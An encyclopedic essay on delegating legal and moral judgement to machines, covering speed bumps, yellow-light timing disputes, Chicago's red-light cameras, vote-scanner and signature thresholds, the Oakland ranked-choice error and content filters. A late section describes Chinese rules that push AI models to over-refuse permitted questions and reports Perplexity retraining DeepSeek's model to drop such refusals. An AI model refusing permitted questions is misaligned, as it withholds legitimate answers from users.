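# Delegating moral and legal judgement to machines: from enforcing codes to automated decisions

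## What changes when a machine judges instead of enforcing?

Delegating moral or legal judgement to a machine means letting a device or program decide what a code requires of someone. A code here is a body of norms, such as a highway code, a tax statute, the commandments of a faith or the terms on which a platform lets people work. It does not mean computer code, which is better called software. Machines have long helped to carry out codes. A turnstile keeps out passengers without tickets, and a traffic signal holds cars back at a crossing, but people decided beforehand what everyone had to do. Newer systems do part of the deciding. Software now assesses whether a benefit claimant was dishonest, whether a ride-hailing driver should lose his account, and how close a car may pass to a cyclist.

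Slowing cars outside a school illustrates the difference between enforcing and judging. The town can install a speed bump. The council and its engineers set the norm when they choose the bump's place and height, and the bump then enforces it by making fast driving unpleasant and hard on the suspension. Nobody can make an exception. An ambulance gets the same jolt as any other speeding vehicle, and anyone who thinks that is wrong has to get the bump removed.

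Or the town can install a speed camera. Here the legislature or the council has fixed a limit, say 50 km/h, and the camera records the cars that break it. Drivers can still speed if they are willing to pay. In the older arrangement an official looks at the photograph before the fine goes out, so there is someone who can let the ambulance off, and behind him a court that can hear a driver who was rushing his wife to hospital. (Many authorities have since automated the fine as well.)

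Now suppose the street has no bump or camera, and the car has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. The legislature still sets the speed limit and usually adds a duty to drive with care. But 50 km/h can be within the limit and still far too fast when it is raining and children are standing between parked vans. The driver used to work out that 20 km/h was the right speed in those conditions. Now the software does, using sensor readings and the safety margins its developers chose. The software also handles exceptions. Whether the car may cross a solid white line to get round a fallen branch depends on how the developers built the system, and the passenger will often have no say.

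The bump and the camera *enforce* a norm whose content someone has already settled. They make people follow it or help to penalise those who do not. The driverless car *judges*, which means it decides what a norm requires in a particular case, including how to weigh conflicting reasons such as the passenger's hurry and the child's safety. Saying that a machine judges describes only the task it performs and does not imply that it has understanding or a conscience.

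Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A *rule* fixes the answer in advance ("50 km/h"), while a *standard* leaves someone to judge each case ("drive with due care"). Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they sometimes give the wrong answer, such as allowing 50 km/h on sheet ice. Standards can fit the case, but the outcome then depends a good deal on who applies them. *Discretion* is the room a decision-maker has to choose among lawful outcomes. For example, a police officer who stops a driver for doing 55 may be free to either fine him or let him go with a warning.

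In *Automation*, the philosopher Pencolé (2021) draws on Hegel and Jürgen Habermas to explain why people would hand over enforcement or judgement. A person who tries to live by general norms has to work out what they require in a complicated situation, be motivated to follow them even against his own interests, and know where his own duty stops. Law reduces these burdens by drawing a more or less clear line between negligence and accident, attaching penalties, and dividing up responsibilities. But a law simple enough for people to apply cannot give the perfectly just answer every time. Pencolé argues that technical systems can reduce the same burdens, provided that the community still recognises its own norms in them. In his terms, a speed bump helps only with motivation, because every driver already knows that he should slow down near a school. A driverless car also removes the burden of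 working out what to do.

### Latour's seat belt and door-closer

Much of the vocabulary comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) describes a morning when he was in a bad mood and decided to break the law by driving without his seat belt. The car flashed a red light and sounded an alarm, and he held out for twenty seconds instead of his usual ten. He then imagines engineers wiring the belt to the ignition so that the engine will not start until he buckles up. He has his mechanic cut the link, and the engineers respond with a belt that straps him in as the door closes. He can now avoid the belt only by driving with the door open, so driving unbelted has become impossible in practice. "Where is the morality?" Latour asks. Is it in the driver, who accepted the law when he took his licence and then wanted to break it, or in the car that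 makes him obey it? A policeman watching him drive past could not tell him from a driver who buckles up out of habit.

He argues that the good behaviour belongs to the whole assembly of driver, car, engineers and police. Sociologists who count only human ties and scruples, he says, will never fully explain why people behave as well as they do, because part of the explanation lies in objects.

Latour uses the word *delegation* for a transfer that turns a large effort by many people into a small one. His example is an automatic door-closer, or "groom". One freezing February day in Paris, a notice on the door of a research centre said that the groom was on strike and begged visitors to keep the door shut. Because people do not reliably close doors, the centre could train every visitor, pay a porter or fit a spring, but a porter who has been reliable for two months may fail the next day. Latour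 measures how much work has been delegated to a device by imagining what people would have to do without it.

Devices also impose behaviour on their users, which Latour, following his colleague Madeleine Akrich, calls *prescription*. A door with a strong spring slams, so visitors have to pass through quickly and without following each other too closely. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but it stores its energy from the push of the person coming in. Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not push hard enough, and people with their arms full of packages struggled too, though presumably nobody had intended to keep them out.

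Latour arranges ways of slowing traffic along the same line. At one end is the careful driver who sees roadworks and brakes. Next come a sign, a flag, and a dummy in a yellow suit waving the flag. At the other end is the speed bump, in French *un gendarme couché*, a policeman lying down. (He cites a newspaper report that cardboard police officers had cut speeding in Denmark by a third.) The driver's reason for slowing changes along this line, from concern for other people to concern for his suspension. But all these devices serve the same instruction, "slow down", which a person chose. The devices take over the work of getting people to comply. When judgement is delegated too, the content of the instruction also depends on the machine.

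### Can an artefact be moral?

An obvious objection to Latour is that the seat belt did not intend to do anyone any good. In *Morality in Design*, the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2008) explains that a moral agent needs at least the ability to form intentions and some freedom to act on them, and artefacts seem to have neither. He accepts that artefacts have no minds, cannot act deliberately and are not free, but argues that they still direct what people do and how they see their situation, an influence he calls *mediation*. His best example is the ultrasound scan. By measuring the fold at the back of a fetus's neck, the scan indicates the risk of Down's syndrome, which gives the parents a choice they would not otherwise have had. The parents make the decision, but the scanner helped to create it and set its terms. Verbeek concludes that intention in such cases is "hybrid", spread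 across people and things.

Verbeek treats freedom in a similar way. Critics of speed limiters complain that a driver who cannot speed deserves no credit for keeping to the limit, and may grow morally lazy. Verbeek replies that drivers have never chosen their speed free of outside influence. Powerful engines, wide roads and gentle bends already encourage them to go fast, so leaving out the limiter also influences them. On this view, freedom consists in how a person relates to such influences and does not require their absence.

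Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn (2010) disagree in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, where they defend what they call the Weak Neutrality Thesis: artefacts sometimes affect how we should evaluate an action morally, but they are never moral agents and never bear responsibility for their effects. They accept that technologies affect people, but point out that a man-made path through an Alpine valley also does so, by steering walkers one way rather than another, and it has no intentions. They see the active party as the designer or inventor who decides to make or sell the artefact.

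Peterson and Spahn have the stronger argument about the word "intention". If directing people's conduct is enough, the path qualifies, and the term no longer identifies anything that matters for blame. Yet their thesis is compatible with most of what Verbeek needs. Maarten Franssen and his co-authors, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, point out that a device can carry values without being an agent, because it makes some actions easy and others hard. Experimental evidence supports taking that influence seriously. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machine agents in tasks where cheating paid. People requested cheating more often when they could bring it about without telling the machine precisely what to do. The design of the instructions made people behave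 worse without any machine needing a wicked intention. The influence can also be good, as the title of *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* indicates.

Peterson and Spahn had bridges, word processors and bombs in mind, however, and their argument applies less well to a judging machine. Whoever ordered the speed bump chose what it would do to every car that crossed it, whereas the developers of a driverless car chose methods and margins, and none of them chose 20 km/h for a particular street in the rain. The developers are still the active party, but that explains less about how a particular decision came about. This does not show that the car is a moral agent. The philosopher Christian List has argued, as Franssen and his co-authors report, that some AI systems could in principle become moral agents, if treating them as having intentions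 is the best way to interpret what they do. Whether such systems could then bear responsibility remains an open question.

Another worry is who gets to settle the norm. The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis proposed that people fit water-saving showerheads instead of preaching at each other about long showers. His critics saw a threat to freedom and a step towards rule by engineers. Verbeek (2006) reviews their case in *Materializing Morality* and thinks the charge about freedom fails, because the law against murder also limits freedom and insults nobody's dignity. He largely concedes the charge about engineers, because showerheads, unlike laws, do not come about democratically. He therefore wants users and other affected groups to take part in design. That is easier to arrange for a speed bump, which residents can see and complain about, than for a safety margin hidden in software.

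### A matter of degree

The line between enforcement and judgement is still not sharp, because making even a simple device takes judgement. Latour remarks that a seat belt must hold firm in a crash yet leave the driver free to change gear, and that it must both fasten and release quickly. Engineers had to balance these demands. The door needs a similar balance, since too strong a spring hurts people and too weak a spring lets in the cold.

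Even a speed camera, which seems only to enforce the law, needs someone to decide the speed at which it fires. If the limit is 50, a camera set to fire at 51 will catch more speeding drivers than one set at 57, but because instruments err, it will also catch a few drivers who were within the limit. Setting it at 57 in effect raises the limit, though no legislature voted for the change. Whoever chooses the threshold is judging how much danger, error and public irritation to accept.

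The camera and the car differ in when the judging happens and how much of it is left for the moment of use. The official picks 57 once, before any driver comes along, and anyone can dispute that number. A driverless car's developers also settle a good deal beforehand, but the car computes what to do on a particular street only when it gets there, perhaps in a situation nobody ever considered. Many systems fall in between. A road sign that lowers the limit whenever a sensor detects fog still applies a rule, only a longer one. As more factors are added, such as traffic density, the time of day and the number of pedestrians, at some point it becomes natural to say that the system is judging, though nobody could say exactly where. A rough test is whether a person could have written the answer down before the case arose.

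Software can judge even if it only executes fixed instructions, because those instructions can produce an answer that no person has decided on or even looked at. A cyclist beside a self-driving car is affected by that answer, not by whether the instructions were fixed.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When the answer is bad, people ask who is responsible, and they may mean different things. *Moral responsibility* concerns whether someone deserves blame. Philosophers usually require that the person was free to act otherwise, knew or could have known what would happen, and helped to cause it. *Accountability* means being obliged to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator, a court or an electorate. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

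Blame, the duty to explain and the duty to pay do not always go together. Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist because its software misread a shadow. An engineer who knew of the fault and kept quiet deserves blame. If nobody knew or could have known, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the manufacturer may still have to explain the crash to a safety authority, and the law may still make the manufacturer or an insurer pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many engineers do not meet the usual conditions for blame anyway, because employers and markets limit their freedom and the chain from research to finished product is long. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when someone should answer for a harm but no person meets those conditions.

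## How do traffic signals, voting software and content filters enforce a code?

Like the speed camera, many devices need an exact setting that their code leaves open. A highway code can require drivers to stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop safely, but not specify how many seconds the yellow lasts. An election law can require officials to count every vote without defining how dark a pencil mark must be. An unelected engineer, clerk or contractor often chooses the setting. People rarely notice these choices until one costs someone money or puts the wrong candidate in office.

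### The yellow light

The first traffic signal stood outside the Houses of Parliament in London in 1868. A policeman worked its semaphore arms and gas lamps by hand until the gas exploded a few weeks later. Cleveland, Ohio, put up an electric signal in 1914. An officer in a booth controlled it with a switch and could hold traffic for a fire engine. Timers gradually replaced the officers, who had judged when to change the lights, with intervals that an engineer sets in advance.

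The yellow light has caused the most trouble. In 1960 Denos Gazis, Robert Herman and Alexei Maradudin described what they called a dilemma zone. According to the Transportation Pooled Fund Program, through which American states and the federal government pay for joint road research, a driver in this zone when the light turns yellow is too close to the junction to stop safely and comfortably. The driver is also too far away to get through before the red. He has broken no rule, but he will have to brake dangerously or run the red light. An engineer can remove the zone by making the yellow long enough.

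For a level road the standard formula is:

Y = t + v/(2a)

Here Y is the length of the yellow, t is the driver's reaction time, v is the speed of the approaching car and a is the rate at which it can comfortably brake. A driver who decides to stop travels vt while reacting and v²/(2a) while braking. Anyone closer to the stop line than the sum of these distances has to carry on. At a steady speed v, the farthest of these drivers needs t + v/(2a) seconds to reach the line, so the yellow has to last at least that long.

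For a reaction time of 1 second, a speed of 66 feet per second (45 mph, or about 72 km/h) and braking at 10 feet per second squared, the formula gives a yellow of 1 + 66/20, or 4.3 seconds. The car needs about 284 feet to stop. If the engineer allows only 3 seconds, a car that keeps going covers 198 feet before the red. This leaves a stretch about five cars long, between 198 and 284 feet from the line, where a driver who sees the light turn yellow can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line in time.

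The formula is not in dispute, but someone has to choose the numbers that go into it. The usual value for v is the speed that 85 per cent of drivers do not exceed or, where nobody has measured it, the speed limit plus 7 mph. The fastest 15 per cent then get less time than they need. Not every authority follows this practice, and no national standard specifies which method to use. A survey in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Evaluation of Intersection Safety and Capacity Relevant to Signal Timing* (2025) found that the state used the posted limit while the city of Peoria added 7 mph. On a road with a 45 mph limit, the first method gives a yellow of 4.3 seconds and the second 4.8, which Peoria may round up to 5. Phoenix caps the yellow at 5 seconds and adds any remainder to the all-red interval, when the signal is red in every direction.

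State laws also disagree about what a yellow light means. *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study* (Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues, 2023) describes "permissive" laws, which let a driver enter the junction throughout the yellow, and "restrictive" laws, which let a driver enter only if the car can clear the junction before the red. If the junction is 60 feet wide and the car 20 feet long, clearing it at 45 mph takes another 1.2 seconds, which the formula leaves out. The same 4.3-second yellow can therefore be long enough in one state and too short in another.

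### Mats Järlström and the turning driver

In 2013 a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon, caught the wife of Mats Järlström, who has a degree in engineering. He challenged the ticket by questioning the timing of the yellow light. According to Reason's *Oregon Engineer Has a First Amendment Right to Call Himself an Engineer*, the state's engineering board then tried to fine him $500 for describing himself as an engineer. He sued, and in December 2018 a federal court barred the board from stopping him, as Wilson (2019) reports in *Oregon Engineer Wins Traffic-Light Timing Lawsuit*, written for the law firm that represented him. The ruling protected his right to argue about traffic lights but did not decide whether he was correct about them.

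His point was that the formula assumes a steady speed, which suits a driver going straight on. A driver who is turning has to slow down first and so takes longer to cover the same distance. Gazis, Herman and Maradudin had themselves limited their result to through traffic, but the handbooks adopted the formula and many engineers applied it to turning lanes as well. Järlström's version for a level road is:

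Y = t + (v − u)/a + u/(2a)

The new variable u is the speed at which the car enters the junction. The driver reacts, brakes from v to u, and covers the last stretch at u. If u equals v, the middle term is zero and the formula reduces to the old one. For a driver who approaches at 45 mph and turns at 20 mph, it gives a yellow of about 6.1 seconds. If the yellow lasts only 4.3 seconds, a driver who was just too close to stop, and who slows for the bend as he should, reaches the line almost two seconds into the red.

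In 2020 the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), whose guidance American road authorities commonly follow, issued a revised practice for timing yellow lights. Brenneis (2020), in *New ITE guidelines for yellow light timing*, traces the revision to Järlström's work. The revision lengthens the yellow more at higher speeds. For left turns, according to ITE's *An Update on Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals* (2023), it rises from 3.2 to 3.9 seconds at 30 mph and from 4.7 to 6.9 seconds at 50 mph. Many state engineers were unhappy, and the committee that speaks for them asked ITE to withdraw the guidance and told its members not to adopt it. One state engineer complained that the new term in the timing formula had gone through neither ballot nor peer review, and that it conflicted with the federal manual, which recommends a yellow of 3 to 6 seconds.

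A better objection than the procedural one is that the new formula assumes a turning driver holds his full approach speed until he has reacted to the yellow. Cesme and colleagues doubt this, because many practitioners believe that drivers start slowing for a turn well before any light changes. If they do, the formula makes the yellow too long. Järlström was right that the old formula does not describe a turning car, but the new one can still give wrong times, and only measurements of real drivers can settle the question. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Transportation Pooled Fund Program Quarterly Progress Report* for early 2025, a study of this kind was half finished, with video, laser and vehicle data from dozens of junctions and a final report due that autumn.

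Cesme and colleagues found good support in the literature that longer yellow lights reduce red-light running, but little agreement about their effect on crashes. Longer yellow and all-red intervals also make everyone wait. An engineer who sets their length has to weigh some drivers' fines and some people's safety against everyone else's time, and the code he is enforcing has no rule for doing so.

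### A tenth of a second in Chicago

Chicago used a simpler rule, which the city's *Red Light Camera Enforcement* page gives as 3 seconds of yellow where the limit is 30 mph or lower and 4 seconds where it is 35 mph or higher. In 2014 a reporter applied the engineers' formula to a junction where a driver had just received a $100 ticket. WBEZ's *Are Chicago's shorter yellow lights unsafe, or just unfair?* gives the result as 3.7 seconds, against the 3 seconds that the driver got. The junction was probably not dangerous, because the city then kept the lights red in all directions for a second or two, when the engineers' guideline called for about half a second, so cross traffic waited about as long as it should have. But drivers get a ticket for entering during the all-red and not during the yellow, so by moving 0.7 seconds from the yellow to the all-red the city fined drivers who would not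 have been fined under the formula, and changed little else. Davey Warren, a former federal highway engineer, called this "entrapping drivers into running red lights".

In 2014 Chicago began ticketing drivers on slightly shorter yellow lights. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014) describes how the first camera contractor, Redflex, had to reject any case in which the recorded yellow was shorter than 3.0 seconds. When Xerox took over in February, the city told it to accept yellows of 2.9 seconds or longer. The transport department cited an industry standard that lets a signal's timing vary by a tenth of a second. By the department's count, reported in Brockway's *City Watchdog Slams Management of Red-Light Camera Program* (2014), the city issued about 77,000 tickets that year on yellows of 2.9 seconds, worth $7.7 million.

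The tolerance was meant to allow for errors in the equipment, which was reasonable because no timer is perfect. But the city counted those errors against the driver. Human review did not help, because the staff at two contractors who checked the pictures before a ticket went out used the cut-off that the city had given them. Some of the administrative judges who heard appeals resisted by dismissing tickets with a yellow under 3 seconds. But between 2007 and 2013, drivers contested fewer than 5 per cent of the camera tickets, and the hearing officers cleared them in about one case in ten.

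The inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, found no evidence that anyone had rigged the programme to bring in more fines, but he could not rule it out because maintenance records were missing. Xerox had erased the hard drives of the roadside computers to reuse them. *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* (Streetsblog Chicago, 2014) reports his view that the drivers had basically deserved their tickets, since they had entered on red. In 2018 an Illinois appellate court also sided with the city. According to *Illinois Appellate Court Again Sides With Short Yellow Times*, an article on a site critical of traffic cameras, the judges reasoned that a signal set to 3 seconds might drift up to 3.12 as easily as down to 2.89.

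Both replies are somewhat persuasive, but neither justifies changing the cut-off without an announcement. Ferguson advised publishing such settings and any changes to them. In October 2014 he told the city council that the department had permanently restored the 3-second cut-off (Chicago Office of Inspector General, *Inspector General’s Statement to City Council Committee on Pedestrian and Traffic Safety*, 2014).

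His review also found that for about seven weeks in 2011, the camera at 119th and Halsted photographed cars going as slowly as 5 mph, though the cameras should have ignored any car moving at less than 15 mph. This produced 1,618 extra tickets. A technician inspected the equipment during those weeks and noted no problem with the setting, and nobody has established who changed it or why. At another junction a broken detector let perhaps 45,000 violations go unpunished over four and a half years.

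In 2017, after a study by Northwestern University, Chicago lengthened the grace period between the start of the red light and the start of ticketing from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. The change was expected to cost the city $17 million in a single year (Washington Times, 2017).

### Counting marks on paper

Vote-counting machines have thresholds as well. A modern scanner photographs the ballot and measures how much of each oval is dark. Some voters tick or circle the oval instead of filling it in, or rest the pen in it while thinking. Under a public rule that Georgia's State Election Board adopted in 2020, a scanner must count an oval that is at least 20 per cent full as a vote, ignore one that is less than 10 per cent full, and send anything in between to a panel of people. The middle band is for marks the software cannot classify, and its width determines how many voters get a human reader. Limits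 of 5 and 50 per cent would keep the panels working for weeks. A single limit would leave nothing for them to review, and a voter with a failing pen might lose his vote without knowing it.

An overvote is a mark for more candidates than the voter may choose. Since 2002, federal law has required polling-station equipment to warn a voter who does this and let him correct the ballot. A machine that processes postal ballots can't give that warning, because the voter isn't there. Suppose the voter filled in one oval, crossed it out, filled in another and wrote "this one" beside it. A scanner detects two dark ovals and counts neither, unless its operators have set it to put such ballots aside. Many states tell human counters to look for the voter's intent, which is clear in this case. The scanner applies a rule where a person would apply a standard, and a person may examine the ballot only if the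 race is close enough for a recount.

In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, Norm Coleman led Al Franken by 215 votes out of nearly 2.9 million after the first count. After officials reviewed the ballots by hand and a state board ruled on the disputed ones, Franken led by 49, before the addition of absentee ballots that officials had wrongly rejected. Not all of the shift came from faint or odd marks, but in a race this close, how a machine reads a few hundred of them can decide the result.

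### The blank first rank in Oakland

Ranked-choice voting gives software more to decide. Voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the software eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes, transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the next name on it, and repeats this until someone wins. But some voters leave the first rank blank and put a name in the second. This could mean that the second-ranked name is their first choice, or that they are abstaining from the first round.

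Alameda County, California, which includes Oakland, required the first reading, but its staff used the wrong setting for the November 2022 election. The Election Law Blog explains that the software "suspended" ballots with a blank or invalid first rank, eliminated the last-placed candidate without counting them, and only then returned those ballots to the count.

An invented election shows how this can change the winner. Suppose 105 people rank candidates A, B and C. A has 40 first-choice votes, B has 31 and C has 29. The other five voters leave the first rank blank, and four of them put C second while one puts B second. The correct setting counts these five ballots for their second-ranked candidate in the first round, giving A 40 votes, B 32 and C 33, so B is eliminated. If 22 of B's voters prefer C and 10 prefer A, C wins by 55 to 50. The wrong setting suspends the five ballots in the first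 round, so C is eliminated with 29 votes. If 15 of C's voters prefer A and 14 prefer B, A has 55 votes and B has 45. A then wins even if all five suspended ballots go to B, although C would have beaten A head to head.

Something similar happened in the race for the District 4 seat on Oakland's school board. SFist's *Alameda County Reveals Error in Counting Ranked Choice Votes* (2022) reports that more than 200 ballots were suspended, including 115 for Mike Hutchinson, who had seemingly come last. The county certified the results on 8 December and admitted the error on 28 December, according to Oakland North's *Guess what I just found out — I won the election* (2023), and a recount of the same ballots under the proper setting made him the winner. The registrar said that no other result had changed, in a statement quoted by Ballotpedia (2023). A judge did not declare Hutchinson the official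 winner until 6 March 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *Oakland Unified School District, California, elections (2022)*.

In KTVU's *Election error in Alameda County names new winner in District 4 race*, Sean Dugar of the California Ranked Choice Voting Coalition said the cause was "simply a button that was checked". He was right about the cause, but the button set a rule for how to treat blank rankings, and such rules differ from place to place. Maine and Alaska skip a single blank ranking but stop counting a ballot at two blanks in a row. Alameda's officials had no objection to their own rule and did not know that the software was applying a different one. They found out because FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, ran its own simulation of the count and got a different result. Outsiders could do this because they had the ballot data and knew the rule. Drivers at 119th and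 Halsted could not make a similar check, because they did not have the camera's setting or any way to rerun their tickets.

### Signatures, where software starts to judge

In the examples so far, a person could have written down the right answer beforehand, at least in principle. Checking the signature on a postal ballot is different because the legal question is whether the voter signed the envelope, and no list of rules can settle that. Nobody signs the same way twice, and age, illness, a bad pen or a touch-screen at the licensing office can all make a genuine signature look false.

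Automated signature matching compares the signature on a ballot envelope with one or more on file. The software measures features such as slant, proportions and the shape of the strokes, and combines them into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the envelope goes through without anyone looking at it; otherwise, it goes to a person. An election official chooses the threshold, and a higher one lets fewer forgeries through but gives the staff more work.

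In 2020, Clark County in Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, set the threshold of its signature-checking machine below the maker's recommendation. The machine still accepted only about 30 per cent of signatures, and staff checked the rest. The Trump campaign went to court to stop the practice and lost. Los Angeles County and several large counties in Colorado have also used such software. California law allows the software to accept a signature, but an official must check any signature it fails to match. The county may reject the ballot only if two officials agree beyond reasonable doubt that the signature differs from those on file.

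Vendors of signature-checking software quote accuracy figures, but independent measurements from real elections are hard to find, partly because nobody knows for certain which signatures were genuine. People also make mistakes. In an experiment that Moshe Kam and colleagues published in 2001, lay people wrongly declared about 26 per cent of genuine signatures to be false, against 7 per cent for professional document examiners. Most election workers, with a few hours of training, are closer to the lay people. This supports letting software accept the easy cases, but it is also a reason to worry about the hard ones. When the software does not accept the signature of a voter with an unsteady hand, the decision passes to a clerk who may be tired and who knows the software's result.

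### Winner's low bridges

Highway codes and election laws are public, and most people accept them, but a device can also carry out a social programme that nobody has enacted. The standard example comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), in which the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, had the bridges over his Long Island parkways built too low for buses. This made it hard for poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, to reach his park at Jones Beach, while white families with cars could drive there. If Winner is right, the bridges enforced segregation for decades without signs, guards or a law.

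Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Caro got it largely from one of Moses's former aides. The sociologist Bernward Joerges attacked it in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He pointed out that the law already kept buses and lorries off the parkways, so low bridges were a natural way to save money. Engineers built low bridges over such roads elsewhere, and people without cars had other ways of getting to the beach. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper added in the same year that buses did run there.

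In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella compared the bridges, which the disputants had neglected to do. The average clearance was about 2.7 metres on Moses's Southern State Parkway and about 3.1 metres on two comparable parkways north of the city. This difference fits Caro's account, but it cannot show what Moses was thinking. The safest conclusion is that the bridges were unusually low and Moses's prejudices are well documented, but that the famous causal story goes beyond what anyone has proved, especially about who could reach the beach.

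The dispute over the bridges matters less to Winner's general point than it may seem. A legislature can quickly repeal a ban on buses, but the bridges would still be too low for buses after the repeal. A bridge also carries no record of its purpose, which is why scholars have had to argue about it for a quarter of a century.

### From lists of words to models

Early content filters crudely searched text for forbidden strings of letters. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains a four-letter obscenity. Political filters also relied on matching strings, so Chinese internet users could mention the killings of 4 June 1989 by writing "May 35th", until the censors added that to their list too.

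Word lists also cannot identify which side a writer is on. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2014, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts submitted about 1,200 posts to 100 Chinese social media sites. Automatic filters held back around 40 per cent of the posts for review, including many that supported the government. Because the filters only enforced a list, censors still had to read these posts and make the ideological judgement.

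Language models change this arrangement because they can respond to what a sentence means in its context. Developers collect examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not, train a model to estimate how likely a new text is to break the policy, and choose a cut-off. A post that praises the police in words from a banned list can now pass, and an ironic one with no banned word in it can fail. No official has read either post. The cut-off remains as a setting, however, much like the one for yellow lights. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that its systems would need much higher confidence before taking a post down. It estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals had been mistakes. Much of what users could say changed that month because a company had moved a number. (Meta rewrote some of its rules as well.)

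China has gone furthest in writing an ideology into the requirements for such systems. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold the twelve "core socialist values", which include patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. These values are too open-ended for an engineer to build to directly, so a 2024 technical document, since succeeded by a national standard, set numerical requirements. It lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with incitement to subvert state power. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. The document also requires a list of at least 10,000 keywords,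 so the older method of keyword filtering remains in use alongside the new one.

A service can meet the second pair of figures even if most of the questions it refuses are permitted. If one in every hundred questions from the public is forbidden, a service that only just passes both tests will, out of 10,000 questions, refuse 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and 495 of the 9,900 permitted ones. More than four in five of its refusals are then mistakes. The true share is probably lower, because real questions are mostly easier than test questions, but a provider who fears the regulator more than an annoyed customer has a strong reason to refuse too often.

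In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. Some of this may come from censored training data rather than compliance with the rules. A model trained on a censored internet will contain less information about what the censors removed, and may give a false answer where another model would give a fact.

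Refusals come from more than one place. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's own app saw answers appear and then vanish, which suggests that a separate filter was checking the model's output. People who ran the published model on their own computers avoided that filter but still met refusals and official phrases, so part of the code was in the trained model itself. The American company Perplexity soon released a version that it had retrained to answer the questions the original refused. Retraining was necessary because the ideology was not stored as a list of rules that could be deleted.

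Newer filters that use trained models are harder to inspect. In 2011 researchers decrypted the keyword list in the Chinese edition of Skype, and anyone could then read exactly what it blocked. A trained model contains no such list that even its makers could read. To measure what the models refused to answer, Pan and Xu had to ask them the same questions a hundred times and count the refusals.

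## How did software come to decide cases in place of officials?

Governments were handing decisions to software long before anyone trained a language model to read posts. Tax offices, benefit agencies and fine collectors decide many similar cases under detailed laws, and in the 1960s some of them bought computers to store files and print letters. By the 1990s, such agencies were sending out decisions that no official had made. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two areas of Dutch government, and scholars of public administration still use its names for the stages.

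### Three kinds of bureaucracy

In a *street-level bureaucracy*, officials deal with people face to face and have wide discretion over what each person gets. The term comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued in 1980 that these officials in effect make policy, because their routines and shortcuts determine what a law means in practice. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, officials still handle each case, but they enter the facts into a program that proposes or makes the decision. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, software handles routine cases from start to finish. Staff build and maintain the software, oversee the processing of cases or answer phone calls. An official looks at a case only when somebody objects.

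Dutch student grants moved through all these stages. At first, officials at the education ministry treated a grant more as a favour than a right. They knew many of the students, sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. This personal attention could be kind, but also outrageous. A woman might get less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

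The first computers came in the mid-1960s and only did supporting work, but automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. A program could print standard letters only if the outcomes were standard, which required standard tests based on the same information about every applicant. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposed decision, although the decision was still legally theirs. A new act in 1986 laid down the assessment in such detail that clerks only had to type in the students' forms. Later the students entered their own data, and the agency needed fewer typists as well.

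An *automated decision* is a decision that has real effects on someone and that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. By this test, many Dutch grants were probably already automated decisions when an official still pressed the button.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 they came under Dutch criminal law. A police officer stopped the car, talked to the driver and decided whether a warning would do. If the driver did not pay the fine, a public prosecutor could propose another amount, drop the case or take it to court. At each step someone could ask why the driver had been speeding and whether he had put anyone in danger. That year the Netherlands moved these offences into administrative law, which sets a fixed fine for exceeding the limit by,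 say, 15 km/h, whatever the circumstances. A camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency's computers issue the fine. A driver can appeal to the prosecutor, but few do, and the prosecutor has less to consider than before. According to Bovens and Zouridis, he could no longer reduce the fine if a driver proved that a road sign had been missing.

The legislature made most of a driver's excuses irrelevant, and after that a computer could decide the case without being taught to weigh them.

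Bovens and Zouridis see gains in this. Software decides without seeing who has come by car, and it treats two students with the same data alike. They cite Dutch research that found the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision, because officials relied too heavily on the part it covered. They suggest that the screen-level stage may therefore be the worst of the three.

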